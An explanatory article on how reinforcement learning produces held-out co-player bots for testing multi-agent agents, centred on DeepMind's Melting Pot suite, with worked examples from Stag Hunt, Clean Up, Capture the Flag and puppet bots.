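# Reinforcement learning as a source of test scenarios for multi-agent evaluation

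## What does it take to test agents that act among other agents?

In machine learning, multi-agent evaluation measures how well trained agents act in settings they share with others, such as a busy road or a card game. An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. Its results depend on who else is present, so an agent that scores well with one group may not score well with another. Researchers can train the others with the same kind of training they used for the agent, and use each new group as a new test.

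### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes in response and gives the agent a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. An episode is one run of this process, from a starting state until it reaches an end or a fixed number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes, weighted by their probability.

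The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that must bring samples back to its base. The direct route goes down a steep slope, where the rover is equally likely to earn a reward of 10 or to fall and lose 10, so always taking it has an expected return of 0. A detour past two sites loses a point on each of two days and carries some risk of getting stuck, but its expected return is about 4, even if each step of delay reduces a reward by 5%. The learning algorithm starts with none of these numbers, so it has to try both routes and keep trying the one that currently looks worse often enough to find out whether its early estimate was wrong.

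### Games with several players

The usual model for several agents acting at once is the partially observable Markov game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, defines it for $N$ players by a set of states, a set of possible observations, a set of actions and three functions. The observation function $\mathcal{O}(s,i)$ gives player $i$'s partial view of state $s$. All the players act simultaneously, and their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a}=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s,\mathbf{a})$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and the reward function $\mathcal{R}(s,\mathbf{a},i)$ gives each player's individual reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action.

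An agent that sees only part of the state cannot rely on its current observation alone, so its policy uses its whole history of observations and actions. In most of the games that Leibo and colleagues built, an agent plays for 1,000 steps and is not given the rules. It sees an 11-by-11 window of squares as coloured pixels, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. Its reward depends on every agent's actions, so a policy's return is defined only for a given set of other agents' policies.

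The individual rewards also determine how far the players' interests agree. In pure competition, such as chess or poker, one side's gain is the other's loss and the rewards sum to zero. In games of pure common interest, every player receives the same reward, and the only possible failure is poor coordination. Games of mixed motives lie between these extremes, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player then gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3.

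Leibo and colleagues spread this choice over time. Their players walk around a map collecting tokens for "cooperate" or "defect", and when two meet, the mix of tokens each one carries determines the payoffs. With the numbers above, a player holding three cooperation tokens and one defection token would earn 0.25 against a pure defector, who would earn 4. Before they meet, only the defector's choice of tokens can reveal its intentions.

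In a public-good game, each player is tempted to leave the work to others. In *Clean Up*, another of the DeepMind games, players earn reward by picking berries, which stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty. Anyone can clean the river, but cleaning earns no reward in itself, and the berries it brings back are available to everyone, including players who never clean. If nobody cleans, the group soon has nothing to pick. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) made sure that a clear majority of the test situations in *Melting Pot 2.0* had mixed motives of this sort, reasoning that real life does too.

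### Self-play and private habits

Training requires co-players (the other agents acting in the same game), and the easiest place to get them is the training itself. In self-play, agents learn only by playing with themselves or with others trained alongside them. This approach has a good theoretical basis in two-player games of pure competition. If self-play converges in such a game, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by switching alone, and an equilibrium policy is safe against any opponent. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker.

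The guarantee does not extend to cooperation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a game of ten levers. Two players who cannot confer each pull one lever. They score only if they pick the same one, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so a second pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. If a player from each pair is then matched with the other, the expected score drops to a ninth of a point. Players who had not trained together could reliably score 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, but agents trained for the highest team score will never choose it.

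Each pair has acquired a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem where other solutions would also have worked. Driving on the left is an example. Conventions are harder to spot in richer games. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must guide each other with hints, for a team score of up to 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair of agents that comes to use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". Anyone else would take the hint only as information about blue cards.

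Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by one method, varying only the random starting point and the shape of the neural network. An agent averaged 23.97 points with the co-player it had trained with, but only 2.52 with the others of the twelve. When the researchers added a side task to the training, in which the agent had to predict whether a card was playable, the score with the training co-player barely changed, at 24.09, while the score with separately trained agents rose to 17.65. Self-play scores alone would therefore miss a difference of about fifteen points in how well the two methods work with unfamiliar co-players.

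People are even harder for an agent to work with than unfamiliar agents are. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent that had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to avoid arbitrary conventions. The gap is wide, although the trial was small and Hu and colleagues call it preliminary.

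Results are similar in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The self-play agents in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with a model of human play. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when a human puts plates down on several counters, the trained cooks stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it back, even though they can do every step the next soup requires.

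Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a policy fits its training conditions so closely that it does badly outside them. It also happens when the players are rivals. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran the same training several times and then paired agents from different runs. The proportion of return lost is $(\bar{D}-\bar{O})/\bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the average return of pairs that trained together and $\bar{O}$ is the average return of pairs that did not. In a game of laser tag on a small map, the return fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a map where the players could see less, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72%. In a game of gathering apples, the loss was only 0.3%, which Lanctot and colleagues suggest is because that game requires no coordination.

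A more recent case, *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), follows one pair of competing agents through training. One of them won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training rival stayed near 50% because both were changing together, so that measure did not reveal the decline. The paper describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. That is hard to accept if the contest is zero-sum and symmetric, because an equilibrium policy would at least break even against random moves.

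Agents trained by self-play do not do badly with unfamiliar agents in every game. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five separate self-play runs did about as well with agents from other runs as with agents from their own. Theory can sometimes predict whether self-play will work against new opponents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) identifies a class of games in which it does, and finds that even a miniature Hanabi lies well outside that class. For most sizeable games, no such analysis is available, and the training score looks equally good whether or not the agents will do well with unfamiliar ones.

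### The price of a new test

Researchers in supervised learning, which trains programs on labelled examples, faced a version of this problem long ago. A program that learns to name the objects in photographs may do well by memorizing the photographs it was trained on. So researchers hold back some labelled images and score the program only on those, as in the contests around ImageNet, a large public collection of pictures. If they want a harder or newer test, they label more pictures.

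Reinforcement learning has no such ready supply of new tests. Its agents learn by acting and observing the results, so each new test needs an environment that responds to their actions, with a map, objects, physical rules and rewards. Leibo and colleagues compare building a single test environment to designing and implementing a new computer game. For this reason, earlier suites for multi-agent learning had not focused mainly on performance in new situations.

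The comparison dates from 2021, and language models have since taken over some of the work of building environments. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) generated 1,040 task environments for 80 dollars in model fees, about eight cents each, whereas a person needs hours to build one. But these are checkable errands for tool-using assistants, which are very different from games with several players. In *AutoEnv* (2025), 60% of the environments that a language model devised unaided passed all the checks, and 80% did when people had first reviewed the themes. *RLVE* (2025) tried automatic design but still built all 400 of its environments by hand, because the models often struggled to devise problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) still calls producing variants of an environment by hand or by altering its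 code laborious and error-prone. Environments for at least some kinds of task are now cheaper to build, but good ones still tend to need a person.

A new game may also be the wrong test for private habits. In *Melting Pot*, the public announcement of the DeepMind work, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways in which the world can differ from training. The physical surroundings may change, as when a self-driving car meets different weather, or the other individuals may behave differently. An agent that copes with one kind of change will not necessarily cope with the other. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), cooking agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 newly generated ones, even when their training methods were meant to prepare them for unfamiliar co-players. A test that changes both the kitchen and the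 co-player cannot show which change made an agent fail.

The DeepMind proposal is to test agents in the game they trained in, but with co-players they have never encountered. Developers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like. The test then scores the agents, without further training, as they play with these co-players, which reinforcement learning has produced in advance. Leibo and colleagues compare the reserved co-players to ImageNet's test images. Because the game already exists, a new test requires only a new set of co-player policies.

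Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in July 2021, is a suite of multi-player games with reserved co-players of this kind. Agapiou and colleagues expanded it in 2022. A public contest followed in 2023, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed 26 entries from it.

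## Why can one agent's behaviour serve as another agent's test?

Reserved co-players can turn an old game into a new test because each player's environment includes the other players. If a co-player acts differently, the same action by the player can lead to a different result, even though the map and rules are unchanged. In this sense, as Leibo and colleagues put it, agents "naturally pose tasks to one another". A short calculation makes this claim exact and shows the conditions it depends on.

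### Averaging out the co-players

Suppose a co-player scrubs a dirty river 70% of the time, and the river becomes clean at the next step with probability 0.9 if the co-player scrubs it and 0.1 if nobody does. If an agent is busy elsewhere, the river becomes clean with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The agent's prospects would be the same if there were no co-player and rain cleaned the river with probability 0.66.

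Leibo and colleagues apply this averaging to whole games. They call the game without its players the substrate, which includes the map, objects, physical rules and rewards. The trained agents under test come from the focal population. Their co-players, called bots, come from the background population, a set of pre-trained agents that the focal population has never encountered. A scenario is a substrate in which bots fill some of the player slots and the agents under test fill the rest.

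Take a game with $N$ players, $m$ of them under test. Let $\mathbf{a}_F$ be the joint action of those $m$ agents and $\mathbf{a}_B$ the joint action of the bots. Assume for now that each bot $j$ has a fixed policy $\pi_j$ that depends only on the current state $s$. The probability that the next state is $s'$ is then

$$\mathcal{T}'(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}_F)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_B}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,\mathbf{a}_F,\mathbf{a}_B)\prod_{j\in B}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

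For every combination of actions the bots might take, the formula multiplies the probability of that combination by the probability that it leads to $s'$, and then adds up the results. The same weights give the average reward of each agent $i$ under test:

$$\mathcal{R}'(s,\mathbf{a}_F,i)=\sum_{\mathbf{a}_B}\mathcal{R}(s,\mathbf{a}_F,\mathbf{a}_B,i)\prod_{j\in B}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

The bots no longer appear as players on the left-hand side of either equation, so the $N$-player game has become an $m$-player game. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) shows that a single agent under test faces an ordinary one-player decision problem, and that one of its best responses (the policies that earn the most against the given co-players) picks a definite action in each state. With two or more agents under test, each agent's result still depends on how the others under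 test behave.

Swapping one set of bots for another changes the $\pi_j$, and through them $\mathcal{T}'$ and $\mathcal{R}'$, but not the original $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{R}$.

### The Stag Hunt

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Melting Pot's version, hunting stag earns 4 against another stag hunter and 0 against a hare hunter, while hunting hare always earns 2. If a share $p$ of the co-players an agent meets hunt stag, then hunting stag earns $4p + 0(1-p) = 4p$ on average. Stag is therefore the better choice when $p > 1/2$, and hare is better when $p < 1/2$.

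Agapiou and colleagues built scenarios for both extremes, placing a single agent under test with seven bots that always hunt stag or with seven that always hunt hare. The map, tokens and payoffs are identical. Under the simple payoffs above, an agent that always hunts stag earns 4 per meeting among the stag hunters and nothing among the hare hunters, while an agent that always hunts hare earns 2 in both scenarios. Both average 2 across the two scenarios, but an agent that watches what the others collect and does the same averages 3. If only one scenario were used, one of the inflexible agents would get the highest possible score.

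The full game is more complicated because players commit to a strategy by collecting tokens and may hold a mixture. An agent with a fraction $x$ of stag tokens that meets a co-player with a fraction $y$ earns $4xy + 2(1-x)$, or $2 + x(4y-2)$. Mixing therefore never beats the better pure choice, and the threshold is still one half. However, in the 2021 version the player who earns less from a meeting leaves the map for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter loses time as well as reward, which probably puts the true threshold somewhat above one half. Being able to choose partners, on the other hand, favours hunting stag. In a scenario with both kinds of bot, Agapiou and colleagues expect a good agent to look for the stag hunters, so $p$ must be the share of stag hunters among the players it meets, which may be much higher than their share on the map.

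### Bots with memories and hidden identities

The formula above assumed that a bot acts on the current state alone, but policies in Melting Pot can also depend on the past, as those of some Stag Hunt bots do. Agapiou and colleagues call one type "hair-trigger grim reciprocators". These bots hunt stag until any partner plays hare against them once, then hunt hare for the rest of the episode. All the players may stand on the same squares with the same tokens at two different moments. The bots can still hunt stag after one and hare after the other, so no set of probabilities that depends only on the visible game can describe both cases.

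Adding the missing information to the state fixes this. Zhu and Lin prove that if the co-players rely on the last $K$ steps, including those steps in the state makes the game an ordinary decision problem again. They also prove that the agent's memory needs to be no longer than its co-players'. If the co-players' memories differ in length, the agent's must match the longest. A grim reciprocator falls outside this result because it never forgets, but it is enough to add one bit for each such bot, recording whether anyone has betrayed it. If a bot is a neural network with a memory, the state must include the contents of that memory.

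Averaging over a partner's possible identities causes a subtler problem, because it hides what an agent can gain by learning which partner it has. In another scenario, the agent's only partner is either a committed stag hunter or a committed hare hunter, chosen with equal probability and fixed for the episode. The agent can hunt stag at the first meeting and copy the partner from then on. Over ten meetings, this earns 40 with a stag hunter and 18 with a hare hunter, an average of 29. If the partner instead tossed a coin at each meeting, the agent would earn 20 on average, whatever it did. Treating the fixed partner as one that hunts stag half the time would therefore understate what the agent can earn by 9 points.

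Zhu and Lin find this kind of averaging harmless in a game with a single state where neither side uses memory, but not in general. The correct treatment includes the bot's identity in the state, where it stays fixed for the whole episode and hidden from the agent. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, likewise describe co-players' policies as a hidden variable of the state. A one-player problem with a partly hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, and *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) points out that an agent needs memory to solve one. In one of Knott and colleagues' cooking tests, for example, the partner stands still, and the agent cannot tell from a single observation whether the partner has paused briefly or stopped playing.

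The reduction to $m$ players is therefore exact, provided that the state includes the bots' memories and identities. This makes the state much larger but does not change the type of game, since the agents under test could already see only part of the state. However, Zhu and Lin show that a best response to a randomly drawn co-player may need more than any fixed length of memory and is hard to compute. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) considers an agent that holds beliefs about other agents, which may hold beliefs about it in turn, and so on without limit. Exact solutions in this framework can only be approximated. A test designer can avoid this regress by using fixed bots, because whatever a fixed bot works out about the other players is part of its memory, which the state already includes.

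### Bots that learn

A bot can respond to the agent under test and still be part of a fixed environment. In a repeated game of rock, paper, scissors, Agapiou and colleagues use a bot that always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice. The bot's rule never changes, although it appears to learn, so an agent that cycles through rock, scissors and paper will win every round after the first. Zhu and Lin count even a strategy that "learns" during a match as a single strategy, as long as the player chooses it beforehand and keeps to it.

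If bots keep updating their networks between test episodes, the fiftieth episode is a different task from the first, and two agents tested one after the other face different bots. The whole series could count as one long episode, with the bots' changing networks as part of the state, but an agent's early play would then affect its later test, and the series would yield only one result. Melting Pot avoids these problems by using bots that have finished training.

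### Where the idea came from

In a 1984 book, the political scientist Robert Axelrod described tournaments he had run between strategies that other researchers submitted for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo and colleagues note that doing well in such a tournament requires generalization, because each entry must play against the others. Each entry's score also depends on which other strategies are entered. A strategy that always defects will do well among unconditional cooperators and badly among strategies that retaliate. However, the organizer has to use the strategies that entrants submit and cannot request a kind of opponent that is missing.

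*Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed Markov games as a model for several agents that all adapt. The standard theory of the time could represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman observed that in many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent. His experiments also included an early example of a test generated by reinforcement learning.

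The game was a simple two-player form of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q, a method that prepares for the opponent's most damaging reply, and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices. One policy of each kind learned against a random opponent and the other against a learner of its own kind. All four then won more than 99% of their completed games against a random opponent. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the Q-learning policies won none. Q-learning produces policies that always act the same way in a given position, and in this game there is a perfect defence against any policy that attacks so predictably.

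Both tests used the same field and rules, and only the change of opponent revealed the weakness. A third test, against an opponent that Littman had written by hand, shows the risk of relying on any one co-player. One Q-learning policy won 76.3% of its games and the other only 26.1%. Littman attributed the better result to luck and thought that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the order.

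José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2011 when considering how to define intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed measuring it by an agent's success across a wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) summarises the 2011 paper as arguing that a more realistic definition must give more weight to environments containing other agents with social abilities, and cites this as a reason for using Melting Pot in the 2023 contest. The argument addresses what tests should contain but does not provide a way to make them.

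### Co-players for training and co-players for testing

Meanwhile, other researchers were using the same effect to train agents. In a game of hide-and-seek, each improvement by the hiders gives the seekers a new problem to solve, and vice versa. A sequence of tasks that arises this way, without anyone having to design its stages, is called an autocurriculum. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that projects on Capture the Flag and the video games Dota and StarCraft II had already used agents to create tasks for other agents. Those projects also measured generalization with opponents kept out of training. Melting Pot extended the practice from competitive games to a broad range of cooperative and mixed-motive ones, and made it the basis of a public benchmark.

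During training, it helps if the co-players improve along with the agent, so that it always has new problems to solve. During testing, however, the co-players must stay the same so that scores are comparable, and the agent must not have practised with them.

The 2023 contest shows how hard it can be to keep practice and test scenarios separate. According to Trivedi and colleagues, teams could use 22 public scenarios as they wished, while the organizers held back another 51. For ten days, however, teams could submit agents to 12 of those 51, see the scores and adjust their work. The final ranking used all 51, so nearly a quarter of the test had already influenced some entries. Still, the teams never had access to the hidden bots' code, and a score reveals much less than practice would.

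In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that some researchers questioned whether the agents in his soccer experiments should have stopped learning for the test. An agent that continues to learn could correct a habit as soon as an opponent began to exploit it, so it might not need a policy that is safe in advance. Littman grants that separating training from testing is awkward, but thinks it reasonable to want training to produce a good policy that no longer learns, as is standard in other branches of machine learning. He suggests there is room for evaluating agents both with and without learning during the test. Zero-shot tests such as Melting Pot's allow no further training, so the only adaptation they can measure is how well an agent adapts within an episode by using its memory.

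### A different task may still be a poor test

The reduction proves that new bots can change the task, but not that they change it for every agent. An agent that always hunts stag will never provoke a grim reciprocator, so for that agent, a scenario with grim reciprocators is the same test as one with bots that hunt stag unconditionally. Groups with 60% and 90% stag hunters define different games, but the better choice is the same in both. In some substrates, co-players may hardly matter. Leibo and colleagues describe an apple-gathering game in which a single player can defend a room full of apples, which in effect splits the game into separate one-player problems. The number of scenarios in a suite is therefore an upper limit on the number of distinct things it tests.

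New bots can also make a task easier. In one game, players score by collecting the same colour as the player they meet, and Agapiou and colleagues include a bot that copies the agent's colour from the previous round. They expect this to be easy, since an agent can succeed by never changing colour. Littman's random opponent was too weak to distinguish between four policies of very different quality.

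A difficult scenario also may not measure the skill its designer had in mind. Knott and colleagues designed some of their cooking tests to require memory of what the partner had been doing. To check these tests, they ran a planning program that kept almost no record of the past, expecting it to fail. It passed 75% of them, more than the trained agents did, even though those agents had memory. Acting sensibly in the present was apparently often enough. Other scenarios test a clear skill of uncertain value. In a variant of the colour game, the three colours are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and one bot almost always picks the colour worth 1. An agent does best by going along with the bot, but the importance of that ability depends on how often the agent will meet such inflexible partners in use.

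A test must also be fair, and bots can easily make it unfair. Knott and colleagues note that a cook who stands at the serving counter can stop every soup from being delivered, so every agent would score zero, however good it was. A test is also unfair, though less obviously, when the agent cannot find out what kind of partner it has. If the agent met the Stag Hunt partner of unknown type only once and could not watch it beforehand, both choices would average 2, and the most perceptive agent would do no better than the least perceptive. To avoid hopeless situations, Trivedi and colleagues used only scenarios in which an agent could both reach its own goals and raise the total reward of all the players.

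Fairness is harder to judge when the bots behave in ways that never came up in training. ImageNet's test photographs are of the same general kind as its training photographs, but the bots may not resemble an agent's training partners. Leibo and colleagues accept that a population trained by self-play can do well only if its training has explored behaviour similar to that of the bots. A developer might object that an agent cannot prepare for grim reciprocators if none ever emerged in its training. This objection is strong if the aim is to compare learning methods on equal terms, but much weaker if the agent will later have to deal with strangers, who may not behave like its training partners.

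## How are the co-players for a test made?

Ordinary training may never produce a grim reciprocator, so the designers of Melting Pot first decide how a bot should behave and then arrange its training to produce that behaviour. Leibo and colleagues divide the work into three steps. In specification, a designer chooses a behaviour and a way to reward it. In training, the bot learns the behaviour among other bots. In quality control, the designer tests the finished bots and rejects those that do not behave as intended. For the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues reused existing bots or made new ones by the same procedure. According to Google DeepMind, Melting Pot now has over 256 scenarios on more than 50 substrates.

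### Rewarding events

The software that runs a Melting Pot game emits a signal, called an event, whenever something notable happens, such as one player eating an apple or zapping another with a beam. An event can also depend on who was involved and where. During training, a designer can give a bot a numerical reward, called a pseudoreward, for an event, either on top of the game's own reward or in its place. In the rock, paper, scissors game, pseudorewards produced bots that collect only rock. In a chemistry game, where players must keep two cycles of reactions running, Leibo and colleagues rewarded some bots for the food from only one cycle. Those bots learned to ignore the other cycle, so the agents under test have to run it themselves.

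In Capture the Flag, two teams of four try to carry the opposing team's flag back to their own base. Agapiou and colleagues note that players acting at random rarely manage this, so a bot that earned a reward only for a capture would have almost nothing to learn from at first. The designers therefore also rewarded the steps that lead to a capture:

| Event | Pseudoreward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
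| Zapping the opponent who is carrying the flag | 2 |
| Returning the team's own dropped flag to base | 3 |
| Picking up the opposing team's flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opposing team's flag | 25 |
| The opposing team captures the flag | −25 |

The relative sizes of the rewards matter as much as which events are rewarded. One capture is worth 25 ordinary zaps, so a bot can score well by going for the flag. If a zap earned 10 points, a bot might learn to hunt opponents and ignore the flag.

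In King of the Hill, two teams compete to cover a central area with their own colour, and each member of a team earns 1 point for every time step in which the team controls it. Bots trained on this reward spend most of their time near the centre. Leibo and colleagues trained other bots on a pseudoreward that gave nothing for control itself, but 1 point for each opponent they removed while their team was in control. With the V-MPO learning algorithm, this produced bots that wait where removed opponents re-enter the game and zap them as they appear. The tactic also works well under the game's real reward. The best reply is to run straight to the centre, which forces the bots to abandon their ambush and come back to defend.

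### Why the bot has the easier task

Reinforcement learning can produce a test that agents trained by reinforcement learning then fail, because the bot and the agent under test have very different things to learn. The agent sees only coloured pixels and receives only the game's own reward. To become a useful cleaner in *Clean Up*, it would have to discover that cleaning makes berries grow later and some distance away. A designer who wants a bot that cleans can reward each act of cleaning directly. The bot then needs to learn how to reach the river and use its cleaning beam, but not how cleaning affects the berries.

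The designer's rewards can also use privileged information, meaning facts about the game or the other players that no player can see. For example, a reward could depend on an event outside the bot's view. The cooking games in Melting Pot give some idea of how much a well-chosen pseudoreward can help. They include an optional pseudoreward tied to the cooking pot, and most earlier research on such games used some form of it. Agapiou and colleagues left it off when they trained agents for their own benchmark, and they attribute the agents' very low scores to its absence.

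The agent's task is also harder than the bot's. A bot that always plays rock needs no judgement, but to beat it an agent has to notice what the bot is collecting, recognise the pattern and collect paper, all within one episode.

### Puppets

Some behaviours are hard to express as a single reward. For example, a bot that cleans the river only while others are cleaning would need a reward for cleaning in some circumstances but not in others, and it would have to learn to distinguish them using a partial view of the map. For such cases, Leibo and colleagues use a method they call the puppet, in which a neural network learns several simple behaviours and a short hand-written program chooses between them.

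The designer begins with a list of goals, each tied to an event in the game. The network receives the current goal as a one-hot vector $g$, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that goal's position. With two goals, cleaning could be $(1,0)$ and eating $(0,1)$. The network converts $g$ into an embedding $e(g)$, a list of numbers learned during training. The part of the network that holds its memory then takes the embedding and the processed image as inputs.

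The network does not produce one policy per goal. Instead, it produces several component policies $\pi_z(a\mid x)$, each giving the probability of action $a$ after observation $x$, and mixes them:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z \alpha_z(e)\,\pi_z(a\mid x),\qquad \alpha(e)=\mathrm{SoftMax}(e).$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two components, and in a given situation the first fires the cleaning beam with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1. If the embedding for cleaning is $(2.2, 0)$, the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, and the bot fires with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the embedding for eating is $(0, 1.4)$, the weights are about 0.2 and 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.24. The network learns the embeddings from experience, so it can learn which skills the goals have in common, such as walking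 around obstacles.

During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the bot earns a reward for following the current goal. This gives it practice at switching goals mid-episode. For instance, a bot may be standing in the river when its goal changes to eating, and it must then find its way back to the berries. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, the network also estimates future reward separately for each goal and adjusts for the different sizes of the rewards, which should keep a goal with large rewards from dominating the others.

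After training, the designer writes a Python script with rules of the form "if this event happens, run that behaviour". A grim reciprocator fits this pattern well, since it needs only two behaviours. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one type of grim reciprocator forgives the first defection and turns hostile after the second.

The bots in a two-player game called Coins show how much variety such rules allow. Each coin matches the colour of one of the players. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agapiou and colleagues describe a generous bot that takes only coins of its own colour until its partner has taken three of those coins within 150 steps. It then takes coins of either colour for the next 150 steps. A harsher bot retaliates for 100 steps after the first stolen coin. A third bot spends the first 75 steps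 of its retaliation going after its partner's coins, even though this lowers its own score. Each of these limits and durations is a single number in the script, so a designer can make a new bot by editing one line, without retraining the network.

Puppets have an unnatural advantage because their scripts continue to receive privileged information about events during the test. An ordinary bot benefits from such information only during training, through its rewards, and afterwards has to rely on its own observations. A puppet can therefore respond to events outside its field of view, which no co-player limited to the same observations could do. For example, an agent under test might reasonably but wrongly assume that a distant bot cannot react to it leaving the river.

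### Training among likely strangers

A bot is also a trained policy, so it can develop habits that work only with familiar partners, the same kind of habits it is supposed to expose in other agents. If a rock specialist has trained only with other specialists, it may stop behaving as intended when it meets an agent that chases or avoids it. The test would then measure how the agent copes with a malfunctioning bot.

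To guard against this, Leibo and colleagues train bots alongside others that are likely to resemble the agents under test. In the rock, paper, scissors game, the specialists trained with "free" bots, which received only the game's own reward. The agents under test will learn from the same reward, so they may well behave similarly. The free bots usually do not appear in the finished scenario.

The choice of training partners can also create a behaviour without any pseudoreward. Leibo and colleagues trained "gullible" bots on the game's own reward, but alongside bots that each played only rock, only paper or only scissors. The gullible bots learned to watch what an opponent collects and choose whatever beats it. This works against an opponent that never switches, but an agent under test can defeat a gullible bot by starting to collect rock, waiting until the bot goes for paper, and then switching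 to scissors. The designers deliberately overfitted the bot to predictable opponents to test whether an agent can find and exploit the weakness.

Agapiou and colleagues trained two kinds of greedy visitor for *Commons Harvest: Open*, an apple-gathering game. One kind lost points for every zap, so it learned not to zap. The other received no pseudorewards but trained among bots that earned points for zapping, and it became quick to zap others and good at dodging. Both kinds strip the trees bare if they can, so the agents under test have to keep them away from the apples. This should be harder with the visitors that fight back.

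This kind of preparation still involves guessing about agents that do not yet exist. The free bots are trained with the learning algorithms available when the designers make the scenario. Agents trained years later by another method may behave in ways the bots have never encountered, and a bot might then stop behaving as specified. Leibo and colleagues see progress in learning algorithms as an advantage for the suite, because designers can use it to train better bots. This helps only new scenarios, because the bots in existing ones do not change.

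### Checking and choosing bots

In quality control, each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots whose policies no longer change. Only some of these bots trained alongside the candidate. If a bot was trained to bring about a certain event, the designers check that it does and reject it if it doesn't.

A check of this size can catch a bot that never learned its behaviour, but it can miss one that occasionally lapses. If a bot lapses in one episode out of ten, the chance of seeing no lapse in 10 episodes is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 30 episodes, the chance falls to about 4%. These figures assume that the bot lapses equally often with all partners, but it may lapse more often with the unfamiliar agents it will meet in the real test.

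A bot may also earn its pseudoreward without showing the behaviour that the designer had in mind. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, avoid this risk by doing without rewards for their bots. A language model writes short descriptions of different ways to play, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and then writes a program that plays in that way. A second model, which can interpret images, examines screenshots and records of the program at work. The program plays $M$ times from different starting positions, and its adherence to the description $b$ is

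$$\mathrm{Adh}(\pi,b)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{VLM}(\tau_m,b),$$

where $\tau_m$ is the record of run $m$ and $\mathrm{VLM}$ is 1 if the second model judges that the run fits the description and 0 if it does not. If the score is too low, a further model suggests changes and the program is rewritten, until it reaches the target or runs out of attempts.

Teiletche and colleagues found that these programs followed their descriptions more faithfully than policies trained by reinforcement learning on rewards that a language model had written. This suggests that rewards are a rather unreliable way to specify behaviour. However, the result may not carry over to Melting Pot, where people choose the rewards and check the bots, and many games have far more than two players. Teiletche and colleagues also used the generated partners for a different purpose, to train a cooperative agent, and tested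 that agent with hand-scripted partners.

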